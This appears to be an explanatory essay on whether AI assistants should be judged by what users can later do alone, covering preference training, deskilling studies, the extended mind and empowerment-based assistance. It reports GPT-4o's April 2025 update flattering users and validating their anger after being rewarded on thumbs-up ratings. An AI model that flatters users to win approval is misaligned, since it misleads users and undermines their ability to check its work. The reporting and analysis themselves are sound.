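# Should an AI assistant's helpfulness be judged by what the user can later do alone?

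## Two ways to judge help: the result now and the ability left afterwards

Developers train and test AI assistants such as ChatGPT mostly on whether their answers are correct and whether readers like them. Some researchers in psychology, education and computer science have proposed also looking at what the user can do later without the assistant. The dispute is about two quantities. Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while the assistant is available. Independent capacity is what the same person can do on the task without it, including the willingness to keep trying.

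Suppose an office worker has to combine sales figures from three branches into one spreadsheet every Monday, and asks an assistant for a short program to do it. The assistant could give her a finished program that works, and the job would take five minutes. Or it could write the part that opens the files, explain how the rows have to match up, and let her write the matching step, correcting her code when she gets stuck. That would take most of an hour, and her version would be a little clumsy. The next Monday, one branch has renamed a column, the program stops with an error, and she is at a client's office without access to the assistant. If she wrote the matching step herself, she can find the line and change it, but with the finished program she has to look for the problem in forty lines she has never read.

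Anyone judging the two answers on the first Monday would prefer the finished script, but by the second Monday they would prefer the slower answer. The example is contrived to produce this reversal. She might have read the finished script carefully and learned from it, or given up on the slower answer after ten minutes. And if the assistant had been available on the second Monday, she would have pasted in the error message and got a fix.

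AI help can improve a user's immediate result but leave them remembering less. In an experiment reported in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI help scored 89% on a coding assessment and students without it scored 69%, but the students who had help retained less 48 hours later.

### How preference training works

Developers judge help by its immediate result partly because of how they build assistants. A language model trained only to predict the next word in a large body of text makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model at that stage of training. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training,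 answered in two sentences and stopped.

Much of that further training relies on preference signals: ratings, choices between answers and other reactions that people give during a session. The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, goes like this:

1. Developers train the model on examples of good responses, so that it follows instructions.
2. People see two answers to the same request and say which is better. Some interfaces offer a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers usually reduce to a plain A or B.
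3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes a request and an answer and returns a score, and training adjusts it until the answers people chose tend to outscore the ones they passed over.
4. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The reward model is used because nobody could pay people to read every answer the assistant writes in training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that comparisons avoid the inconsistency of numerical scores.

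This procedure collects data only at the moment of the answer. The rater sees a conversation and two candidate replies, and picks one. Lambert notes that in a long conversation, raters normally compare only the replies to the final message, and the reply they choose need only be better than the alternative. A rater who expects the slower answer to help more later can still choose it, and a developer could instruct raters to think that way. But the reward model would then be learning the rater's forecast, since nobody has checked whether the office worker could fix her script on the second Monday.

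Preference signals are only part of training. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and use AI models as raters alongside people. They have not published the proportions for their latest systems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of what the company considers when setting reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. "Helpful" is the only item that could obviously include what users can later do alone, but the list doesn't define it.

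OpenAI published that list while explaining a failure. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, after small-scale tests in which users seemed to like it. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and the model turned out to flatter people and validate their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. But users can be satisfied for a long time without becoming more capable on their own, as the office worker could be if the assistant kept supplying finished scripts for years.

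### Older versions of the question

Educational psychologists faced this problem decades before chatbots. *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) separated effects *with* a technology, which occur while person and machine work together, from effects *of* it, which remain when the person later works without the machine. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates the difference with a metronome. A pianist may keep better time while it ticks without necessarily keeping better time after she switches it off. In the spreadsheet case, the script that runs on the first Monday is an effect with the assistant, while the ability to repair it is an effect of having worked with the assistant.

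Salomon and colleagues did not choose between the two kinds of effect. They asked whether ability belongs to the individual or to the joint system of person and machine, and offered two views. One stresses the better performance of the partnership, while the other, which they tied to the aims of education, stresses the "cognitive residue" the partnership can leave in the person. These views already contain much of the present dispute. They also argued that both kinds of effect depend on the user's "mindful engagement". If so, the same tool could leave considerable ability in one user and none in another, and an average over all users may describe neither.

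Research on memory and practice makes a related distinction between learning and performance. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as the relatively permanent change in knowledge or behaviour that supports long-term retention and transfer, which is the use of what someone learned on one problem to solve a different one. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or just after it. It fluctuates and can be a misleading guide to how much someone has learned.

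Soderstrom and Bjork review an experiment in which Rohrer and Taylor taught people to calculate the volumes of four differently shaped objects. One group finished its four problems on one shape before starting the next, while the other worked through the shapes in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed-order group did better on a test a week later. Shea and Morgan found a similar reversal with arm movements, on tests ten minutes and ten days after practice. Studies in which trainers physically guided a learner's movements are closer to the case of an AI assistant. Guidance often reduced errors during training, but active practice without it produced better retention.

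In a study for the British Postal Service, Baddeley and Longman trained postal workers to type a new system of postcodes, some with many hours of practice a day and others with the practice spread over more days. Workers on the spread-out schedule retained the skill better but were less satisfied with their training, because they felt they were falling behind the others, and during training they were. Using trainee ratings as a preference signal would therefore have led a manager to choose the schedule with poorer retention.

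These results apply only partly to AI assistants. In the volume, movement and postcode experiments, the learners worked unaided throughout, and the researchers varied only the schedule. When someone who has used an assistant is tested later without it, both the delay and the loss of the assistant can lower their score.

### Losing a skill, never learning it, and missing a tool

Three people in the same office might all do worse than the day before when their AI assistant is down, but for different reasons. A senior analyst wrote scripts for years, then handed them all to the assistant, and finds she can no longer write one. A trainee has had the assistant since his first week and never learned how. Their manager writes scripts as well as he ever did, but writing one by hand takes him all afternoon.

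The analyst's case is deskilling, the loss of a skill a person already had. The trainee never acquired the skill, which medical writers call never-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing these two terms together with a third, mis-skilling, which means learning a distorted version of a skill from the machine's errors. The manager has none of these problems and is only missing a useful tool, like an accountant without a calculator.

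All three show a withdrawal gap, which is the same person's assisted performance minus their unaided performance. The gap is easy to measure but also easy to misread. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) points out that if people perform worse after a useful aid is removed, that is not in itself evidence that using the aid did any damage. People routinely hand parts of their thinking to notebooks, calculators and search engines, which psychologists call offloading, and they are often right to do so.

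Telling the three cases apart requires a baseline other than yesterday's assisted work. For the analyst, the natural baseline is her own unaided work from before she had the assistant, preferably alongside the work of similar analysts who continued without it. The trainee has no earlier skill to measure against and has to be compared with trainees who learned another way. For the manager, either comparison would show no difference. Researchers therefore need to measure the later-capacity effect, which is the difference in independent capacity between people who had one kind of help and comparable people who had another kind or none.

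The cases also differ in how much they matter. If the trainee would never have learned to write scripts anyway, he has lost nothing by using the assistant. The loss is more serious for a doctor who can no longer read a scan without software, because her patients may depend on her noticing when the software is wrong.

### Reading the numbers

The best way to get comparable groups is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives help. Otherwise, people who choose to use an assistant may already differ from the rest. Weaker students may use it more, for instance, and their lower scores later would then make it look harmful. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran such trials online. In the first, 354 people worked on fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant for the first twelve problems, and the rest had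 no help. Everyone then did three more alone. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of those three on average, while the others solved 74%.

Researchers compare results across tests with different scales by using a standardised effect size, which is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). Here the difference is 17 percentage points and the standard deviation is about 38, so the effect size is −0.45. The minus sign means that the assisted group did worse. If scores followed a bell curve, which scores out of three do only loosely, the average person in the assisted group would rank about 33rd from the bottom among 100 people from the other group.

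A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved that figure. The 95% interval here is −0.69 to −0.22. Loosely, these are the effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. More exactly, if researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect. In their second trial, Liu and colleagues compared how often people skipped the final problems and found an effect size of 0.10, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.26. This result is compatible with a modest increase in giving up, no change, or a slight decrease, so it does not show that the assistant had no effect on giving up.

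The interval accounts only for chance. In the first trial, the researchers dropped people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and an assistant can help a weak student pass that second test. This removed 6 of 191 people from the assisted group and 43 of 163 from the other, so the remaining groups were probably no longer alike. The second trial screened people with a test before any help began. The difference in problems solved was smaller, with 71% for the assisted group against 77% for the other, an effect size of −0.20 with an interval from −0.36 to −0.03. This is still a loss, but it is less than half the size of the first trial's and is the better estimate.

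### Three positions and the facts between them

One view is that developers should judge help by what the user can later do alone. Another is that help should be judged by what the person and assistant achieve together, since that is how most people will work. A third is that the user should choose, since she knows whether she wants a finished script or wants to learn how to write one.

Part of this disagreement is about values, and no experiment will settle how much a seldom-used skill is worth to the person who has it. But each position also depends on factual claims, the most basic being whether AI help raises or lowers what users can later do alone. The evidence on this is mixed. Liu and colleagues found losses, but *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on generative AI and human skill, cites an experiment in which ordinary generative AI raised undergraduates'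 unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gain was still there a week later, and by then it was larger for students who had asked the AI to explain concepts than for those who had it write for them. If that pattern is general, the effect on later ability depends heavily on whether the assistant offers scaffolding (help that supports the user's own attempt and shrinks as the user improves) or handover (the finished solution).

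Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so their trials did not measure how long the loss lasts. If it disappears over a short horizon, meaning a short time between the end of the help and the unaided test, developers would have little reason to change anything. The case for judging the person and the assistant together also gets stronger the less often people have to work without an assistant or catch its mistakes, which can take some of the same skill.

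Leaving the choice to users works best if they can tell, when they choose, which kind of help will serve them later. Judging by how satisfied they were, the postal workers could not. Any developer who wanted to act on later capacity would need to measure it cheaply enough to use in training, and to know how much assisted performance users would lose.

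## The case for judging help by later independent capacity

How much assisted performance a developer should give up depends on how much later capacity is worth, and the people who want it counted disagree about that. Write A for assisted performance and C for the later-capacity effect, both measured against having no help and on a common scale. The proposal then comes in three strengths:

- In the strong version, later capacity is the target. The developer picks the kind of help with the highest C.
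- In the moderate version, it is one term among several. The developer picks the help with the highest A + wC, where w is the weight on later capacity.
- In the weak version, it is a limit on harm. The developer picks the help with the highest A, but rules out anything that pushes C below a fixed floor.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the office worker's finished script scores 10 on A and −1 on C, while the slower answer scores 6 on A and +2 on C. The strong version favors the slower answer. The moderate version favors it only if w is above 4/3, because 6 + 2w must exceed 10 − w. The weak version allows the finished script if the floor is −2 but not if it is zero.

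A developer could instead set the floor at the user's own earlier skill, but this would protect the senior analyst and not the trainee.

### The mentor who stops helping

Liu and colleagues found that people solved fewer problems alone after using an assistant. They begin their argument with a student who asks a mentor for the solution to a coding problem. The mentor walks the student through it, and the student keeps coming back with more problems. Eventually the mentor realises that the student is learning to rely on help instead of learning to code, and talks to them about practice. Liu and colleagues think that good collaborators, like this mentor, generally care about the other person's long-term goals and know when not to help. AI assistants, by contrast, answer almost anything at once and rarely refuse except for safety reasons.

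Common tests of AI models reward the immediate answer. *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (2026) looks at MMLU (knowledge and reasoning), HumanEval (coding) and MT-Bench (longer conversations). All three evaluate a system's outputs, "not their effects on users". A model that responded to a HumanEval problem as the mentor would, with a hint and a suggestion to try again, would fail that problem.

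The comparison with a mentor assumes the user is a learner. A student has agreed to be taught, so a mentor can hold back the answer and still give them what they came for. Many users are more like customers. A man who asks an assistant to translate a letter from his landlord wants to know what it says, and a human translator who gave him a grammar lesson instead would be doing a bad job. Mentors also know their students and can see over several weeks whether the help is working. An assistant may get one question from a stranger, and it would be paternalistic to withhold the answer based on a guess about what is good for him.

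Liu and colleagues partly answer this objection. They accept that fractions and reading comprehension may look like jobs for a tool, but call them developmental prerequisites, because people who lack them cannot go on to algebra or critical reasoning. A pupil who asks only for the answers to fraction problems may be giving up subjects she hasn't met yet. That is a good reason to treat schoolchildren as learners even when they ask for the answer, but it doesn't apply to the man with the letter.

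Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get used to answers in seconds start to find unaided work slower and harder, which makes them more likely to ask for help the next time. They also suggest that people who seldom work alone have few chances to find out what they can do. If so, even a customer with no interest in learning a language might begin to give up sooner on other things. But Liu and colleagues offer these only as possible explanations for a loss of persistence. In their trials, people practised one kind of problem and then took a test on the same kind, so the results cannot show whether the loss spreads from one activity to another.

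Liu and colleagues hold the moderate version. They want developers to build users' long-term competence "alongside immediate task completion", but don't say how much weight each goal should get. They expect little from limits on use or from Socratic assistants, which respond with questions instead of answers, and call such measures "band-aids" because the temptation to offload would remain. Yet they also list as an open question whether a Socratic assistant could avoid the losses. Treating the question as open is easier to defend, since they didn't test a Socratic assistant.

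### Preferences as a target

A developer could respond that if users wanted a mentor, they would rate mentor-like answers higher. This assumes that ratings show what people value, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges.

The most common model of human choice in this field treats a rater as someone who usually picks the better option and otherwise errs at random. For two answers, X and Y, it gives the probability of choosing X as

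P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(X) − U(Y))))

U is an answer's value to the rater, and β is how reliably the rater picks the better answer. The choice is a coin toss when β is zero, and the rater almost always chooses the better answer when β is very large. Suppose β is 1 and 73 out of 100 raters choose the finished script over the slower answer. The formula then implies that the finished script is worth one unit more.

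Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from their own interests systematically, which random error doesn't capture. This matters for later capacity because, if every rater overlooks whether the user can later do the task alone, adding ten thousand more raters will make the estimate more precise without correcting the omission.

Ratings are also partial, because raters usually answer a narrow question, such as how well a response follows the instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this as judging whether something is good of its kind, rather than good for the user as a whole. A rater could correctly judge the finished script to be the better script and have no view on whether the office worker should have received it. Sometimes a person may have no settled preference for ratings to capture, because they have no fixed way of weighing a free afternoon against a new skill.

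Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that people have several layers of preference at once: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and broader values. These can conflict, and the conflict can change over time. People often plan to wait for a larger reward while both rewards are far off, then take the smaller one when it comes close. On Friday, the office worker might sincerely intend to learn the matching step, but at nine on Monday, with the figures due at ten, she asks for the finished script. A developer who trains on her Monday choice favors her immediate want over her goal of learning.

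The assistant may also shape the preferences that developers use to judge it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who argued that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. A user who has only ever received finished scripts may come to want nothing else, and her high ratings would then partly result from the assistant's own influence. Kanwal and Tran support the general point with evidence from social media, including an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to the feed shifted the emotions people expressed. This evidence does not show that a chatbot changes how much help its users want.

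### What should replace preferences

These criticisms give developers a reason to distrust ratings, but they don't show that later capacity should replace them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different target, the ideal of a good assistant, which society would have to define. They suggest this assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person wants, help her make an informed choice without making it for her, and leave room for her values to change. Later capacity could be part of that ideal, but they don't make it the standard.

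They also accept rewards based on preferences in narrow settings where people know how to weigh one consideration against another, such as buying groceries, planning travel and solving maths homework. The homework example is awkward for anyone who wants to use their argument to support judging help by later capacity. A pupil may know exactly how she wants to trade correctness against length in a homework answer and still learn nothing from the answer she prefers. Although homework is a narrow task, it is mostly meant to improve what the pupil can do afterwards.

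Kanwal and Tran keep the person's well-being over time as the target and place constraints on how an assistant may pursue it. One requires that the person doesn't regret, at the end of the period, how things went. Another limits how far and how fast the assistant may shift her preferences, compared with what would have happened under some baseline. An assistant could easily meet the first constraint with a user who had grown fond of depending on it, because she might have no regrets. The second constraint might rule out this dependence, but only with a suitable baseline. Kanwal and Tran say that in education the baseline might be a human tutor, but they leave the choice open, along with the numerical limits.

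Another constraint is close to the weak version. When an assistant is unsure what someone wants, Kanwal and Tran want it to favour actions that preserve her ability to shape her own future. They base this on empowerment, a mathematical measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Empowerment differs from independent capacity because researchers usually calculate it with the assistant still present. The office worker has considerable influence over her spreadsheets while the assistant is running, even if she can't repair one without it.

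The worry about adapted preferences also applies to scaffolding. If a user who always receives finished scripts learns to like them, a user who always receives hints may learn to like hints and look down on people who ask for the answer. Her later approval would be no more independent of the assistant than the first user's. Anyone who defends judging help by later capacity therefore needs another reason to think the second user is better off.

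The criticism of ratings does not show that an assistant that does best on every current measure will inevitably feel helpful while working against its users' development. Commercial pressure gives this stronger claim some support, since people tend to leave products that frustrate them. But the outcome is inevitable only if the help people like best always differs from the help that teaches them most. The postal workers did prefer the schedule that taught them less, but ordinary generative AI raised undergraduates' unaided test scores in one experiment. The claim also assumes that developers will never add later capacity to their measures, which is what its supporters are asking them to do.

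### Checking work one cannot do

Being able to do a task alone might matter even to a user who doesn't want to learn, because it could help them catch the assistant's mistakes. Assistants can also flatter users, as GPT-4o did. Someone who can't do a task may struggle to tell whether the assistant did it well, to dispute the result, or to reject it and manage without the assistant. If so, an assistant that makes its users less able to work alone also weakens one of the checks on its own work.

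*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) comes close to this argument. It describes a framework in which a model should do what the user wants, let the user control how that is done, and help the user verify and understand the result. A model that leaves people unable to verify its answers fails the last requirement even if all the answers are correct.

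Verification may depend partly on practice. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, recalls Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation, which holds that people keep their knowledge ready by using it often and seeing whether it works. When a machine takes over the routine cases, people get less practice but must still handle the exceptions, which are the hardest cases. Work Shift's *AI Can't Augment What It Erodes* describes an accounting firm, studied by researchers at Aalto University in Finland, where reliance on automation made staff complacent and less able to assess its outputs.

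But people often judge work they couldn't do themselves. A diner can tell that a soup is too salty without knowing how to make it. The office worker can add up the totals from three branches and check the sum against the script's result. Rousse and Scapini (2026) describe a new kind of expert who directs AI systems, judges the quality of work they may be unable to produce, and takes responsibility for the result. They also warn that the use of AI so far appears to be eroding the entry-level work through which people have historically developed that judgment.

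How much skill a checker needs depends on the mistake. If the script had dropped a branch, the office worker could find out by comparing totals. If it had matched one branch's umbrellas to another's raincoats, the total would still be right, and the worker could catch the mistake only by knowing roughly how the matching works, though perhaps not well enough to write it.

A developer persuaded by this argument should therefore test whether users can find errors, since testing whether they can write a script from scratch could underrate people who check well but produce slowly. The argument also supports the weak version better than the strong one, because a user who can already catch the mistakes that matter gains little protection from further skill. The user's own ability matters less if a colleague, a testing program or a second assistant can do the checking reliably. Users can also refuse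 an assistant's work more easily when they can turn to a competing assistant.

### Losses too small to notice

Ferdman comes closest to the strong version, but she is concerned with broader capacities than writing a script, namely the capacities to know, to create, to form relationships and to exert one's will. Her view, developmental perfectionism, is that people flourish by developing and using these capacities well. On this view, standing on top of Everest is valuable because of the climb, and someone who arrives by helicopter misses most of the value. She concedes that losing the skill of coding or basket-weaving may do no harm, so the finished script alone would not worry her.

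Ferdman is concerned about what she calls capacity-hostile environments, which offer people few occasions to use their core capacities and discourage them from looking for others. She thinks people develop these capacities slowly, by trying things, failing and correcting themselves, and by learning from others who value doing them well. Replacing one activity may be harmless, as when a washing machine frees people from drudgery. But if software takes over writing, searching, planning, navigating and making decisions, people have fewer places left to practise. As fewer people master a capacity, fewer can teach it or explain why it is worth having. Ferdman therefore thinks it unrealistic to expect individuals to resist through willpower alone.

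One of Ferdman's examples is Sunsama, an app that collects a person's tasks, schedules them, moves them when something overruns and reminds the person to take a break. Ferdman thinks tools like this encourage people to follow plans instead of making them. Small decisions about how to spend an afternoon are practice for larger ones, and someone who hands over enough of them may be badly prepared to choose a career. Ferdman accepts that handing over a schedule does no damage if the person uses their capacities elsewhere.

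Šucha (2026) similarly worries that AI systems regulators class as low-risk may reshape human agency through cumulative exposure. Liu and colleagues compare the process to the boiling frog, because each request for help seems harmless until the combined effect is hard to reverse.

How much skill a person loses over time depends on whether the losses continue. If she lost 1% of her remaining skill each month, she would hardly notice the change in any single month, but after five years she would have lost about 45%. If she lost 1% in the first month and nothing afterward, she would still have 99%. A single short session can't show which of these would happen, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects grow or fade with daily use. Ferdman's argument is philosophical and includes no new measurements. She cites studies of declining critical thinking, but Liu and colleagues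 describe two of them as correlational, so those two can't show whether AI use caused the decline.

In a survey of US health-care workers reported by Scientific American, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. People with this worry may not notice when their own skills decline, but they can set aside time to practise if their employers let them.

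Past fears about lost skills have sometimes been wrong. Critics warned that calculators would destroy arithmetic ability, but according to Work Shift, research generally found that students with sustained access to calculators used a wider range of approaches to problems. People may also overvalue an ability because it was hard to acquire, and Rao, in *‘Deskilling’*, quotes The Atlantic's advice to resist "the tug of sentimentality". Ferdman could accept both points about particular skills. Her argument is about replacing many activities at once, and the history of calculators, which replace only one, provides little evidence either way.

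If Ferdman is right, testing assistants one at a time will miss part of the problem. The developers of a scheduling app, a writing assistant and a navigation app might each find that their users do the relevant task almost as well unaided as other people do, even though someone who uses all three has stopped practising for most of her day. An assistant could also raise unaided test scores and still fall short of Ferdman's standard, because she thinks people learn to value their capacities mainly by exercising them in person with others. She therefore wants societies to consider the institutions and rules around products as well as the design of each one.

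## The case for judging the person and the assistant together

People who reject judging assistants in general by what users can later do alone argue that, if the assistant will be there whenever the work comes up, developers should judge how well the person and the assistant do the work together. They compare the assistant to a calculator, which an accountant may use every working day, and no employer asks her to do long division by hand. In the formula A + wC, they would set w, the weight on later capacity, at or near zero for most tasks.

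### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) is the best-known philosophical support for this position. It begins with the computer game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into gaps. A player needs about 1,000 milliseconds to give a shape a quarter turn in her head, but only about 300 to do it on the screen, including the time to choose a button. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit, instead of working that out in their heads. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would call a process thinking when it happened inside someone's head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens on a screen.

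Their main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he learns in a notebook and carries it everywhere. When Otto hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in it and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

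If Clark and Chalmers are right, a withdrawal gap is a strange way to measure someone's abilities. Otto would cope worse without his notebook, but they compare removing such an aid to removing part of a brain. An examiner who tested Otto without his notebook would learn as little about his ordinary abilities as one who tested Inga after a blow to the head.

Clark and Chalmers are "quite sympathetic" to the objection that a person's real abilities are the ones she can take anywhere, but they think it shows only that the connection to the aid has to be reliable. An engineer who always wears a slide rule on his belt can take it anywhere too. Otto leaves his notebook behind when he showers, but short interruptions like this don't matter, since Inga's memory is also no use to her while she sleeps. They accept that there might be a problem if the notebook were often missing when Otto needed it.

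They list four features that make Otto's case convincing:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers consider the last feature debatable, since people might acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

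### Whether a chat assistant qualifies

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail these conditions for most people. An assistant on a phone comes closer to meeting them, because someone who consults it all day about everything has made it a constant in her life and can usually reach it in seconds. The office worker couldn't reach hers at the client's office, but one such Monday a year might be no worse than Otto being without his notebook in the shower.

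Automatic acceptance is harder to achieve safely. Otto can trust his notebook because he wrote it, but an assistant composes most of its answers on the spot, and some are wrong. A user who sensibly checks each answer before acting on it doesn't rely on her assistant the way Otto relies on his notebook. A user who accepts every answer is more like Otto, but she will act on every mistake. Clark and Chalmers imagine a double of Otto whose notebook wrongly puts the museum on 51st Street. The double walks to 51st Street, and they conclude that he believed the museum was there. By the same reasoning, if an assistant became part of a user's mind, its errors could become her false beliefs.

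The user also has not consciously accepted most of the material beforehand, because she has never seen it, so an assistant is closer to a colleague than to a notebook in this respect. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator could hold some of a person's beliefs for her, given enough trust, reliance and easy access. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) instead propose a new category for generative AI. Their "midtended" cognition lies between creative work that a person directs from within and thinking that extends into outside objects.

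Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues group Clark's 2025 article on generative AI with accounts in which unaided performance is not the only legitimate benchmark. Someone who accepts this modest claim can still think unaided performance matters. The theory of the extended mind even gives users a reason to worry about dependence. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with her person. If so, a company that withdrew an assistant from someone who had built her working life around it might seriously wrong her, and she would have been safer if she had depended on it less.

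The theory also doesn't settle what a learner should be able to do. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) view students through extended cognition but still warn that generative AI may reduce their cognitive activity by substituting for it. A pupil's assistant may replace an ability she hasn't yet developed, unlike Otto's notebook, which replaced a memory he was losing.

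### When offloading makes sense

Someone can judge the pair together without believing that assistants are parts of minds. In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) define offloading broadly as any physical action that makes a task demand less thought. People do this when they tilt their heads to look at a rotated picture or set a phone reminder for an appointment. Most people would say the reminder worked even if the person would have forgotten the appointment without it.

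People can also be fairly good at choosing what to offload. *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* describes an experiment in which participants saved the most difficult items from a memory task and used the saved information to remember more. Their confidence in their own memory predicted whether they used the saved information. But Risko and Gilbert warn, in main points reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, that people who misjudge their own abilities may offload badly.

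Whether a skill is worth learning depends on how often a person will need it and how much she would lose without it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the slower answer takes the office worker 55 minutes longer, and that being able to repair the script would save her two hours on the one Monday when she might have no assistant. If she cares only about time, learning is worthwhile when the chance of having no assistant that day is above 55/120, or about 46%. If a late report would instead lose a client worth 40 hours of her work, the threshold falls to about 2%. The case for judging the person and the assistant together is therefore strong for tasks where being stuck is a nuisance, and much weaker where it would cause a large loss.

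### Empowerment

Empowerment, which Kanwal and Tran use in one of their constraints, gives this position a formal version. Researchers can calculate it without asking for ratings or guessing what the person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use a definition from 2005 that, with slightly simplified notation, reads

E(s) = max over p(A | s) of I(A; S′ | s)

The symbols mean the following:

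- s is the situation the person is in now.
- A is the series of actions she takes over a fixed number of steps.
- S′ is the situation she ends up in.
- p(A | s) gives the probability of each series of actions. "Max" means that the calculation uses whichever probabilities produce the highest result, even if she would never act that way.
- I(A; S′ | s) is mutual information, or how much her actions reveal about where she ends up. It equals H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Before a fair coin lands, the uncertainty is one bit.

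Suppose the office worker has two buttons, and each reliably turns her sales figures into a different report. If she is equally likely to press either one, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about which report will appear before seeing her choice, and none after. Her empowerment is the difference, 1 − 0 = 1 bit. With eight buttons and eight different reports, it is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Adding buttons doesn't always increase her empowerment. If all eight produced the same report, her empowerment would be zero, because the result would be certain whichever one she pressed. It would also be zero if each button produced a report at random, because her choice wouldn't affect the result.

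### From moving blocks to finishing code

Du and colleagues wanted an assistant to increase what people can do without taking over. They imagine someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry her to the other end, or it could clear a path and let her walk. To encourage the robot to clear a path, they add the person's empowerment to its ordinary reward:

reward = ordinary reward + c × the person's empowerment

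The number c sets how much her empowerment counts. The first test was a simulation in which a person stood on a grid with a heavy block on each side and wanted to reach a goal that the assistant couldn't see. One assistant tried to work out the goal from the person's movements, choosing between two candidates. It always succeeded when the true goal was one of the two, but only 55% of the time when it wasn't, because it sometimes put a block on the goal. The empowerment assistant always succeeded without guessing the goal, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the other assistant had the true goal among its candidates.

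Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, with a copilot program that could change their commands. Calculating empowerment exactly would have taken too long, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute based on how widely the lander's final positions varied over ten random simulated flights. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot trained with this bonus and 17% of the time with one trained without it. When the researchers set c too high, the copilot mostly hovered and prevented players from landing. Players' comments suggested that the better copilot made the craft steadier but gave them less control over the side thrusters. They landed more often partly because it had taken over some of the flying.

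The 2005 definition counts everything a person could do, including things she never does. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure what she does in practice, which they call effective empowerment:

E(π_H, π_R) = the expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here π_H is the human's way of acting, and π_R is the assistant's (R for robot). At each step t, aₜ is the human's action, sₜ is the situation, and s⁺ is a situation some time later. The formula adds up the mutual information over all steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. If the office worker always presses the first of her eight working buttons, her empowerment is still 3 bits, but her effective empowerment is zero.

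Myers and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, raising effective empowerment also raises a guaranteed minimum for how well people achieve their goals on average. They assume that every situation is reachable, that people choose sensibly but with some randomness, and that goals are spread evenly over all possible situations. The last assumption describes most users poorly. An office worker who needs one report gains little from being able to produce sixty. Myers and colleagues give the more serious example of a family that can travel to fewer places on holiday after having a child. An assistant that maximised the family's options might get in the way of their having the child.

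They tested the method only with simulated people. In one kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored about 91 points with their assistant, 69 with an assistant that moved at random, and 5 with an assistant using Du and colleagues' method.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. Their method, called Empower, trains the assistant to write the obvious parts and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make. It works on tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write:

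1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how probable the next token is, then the next two together, then the next three, and so on.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write exactly that continuation and then stop.

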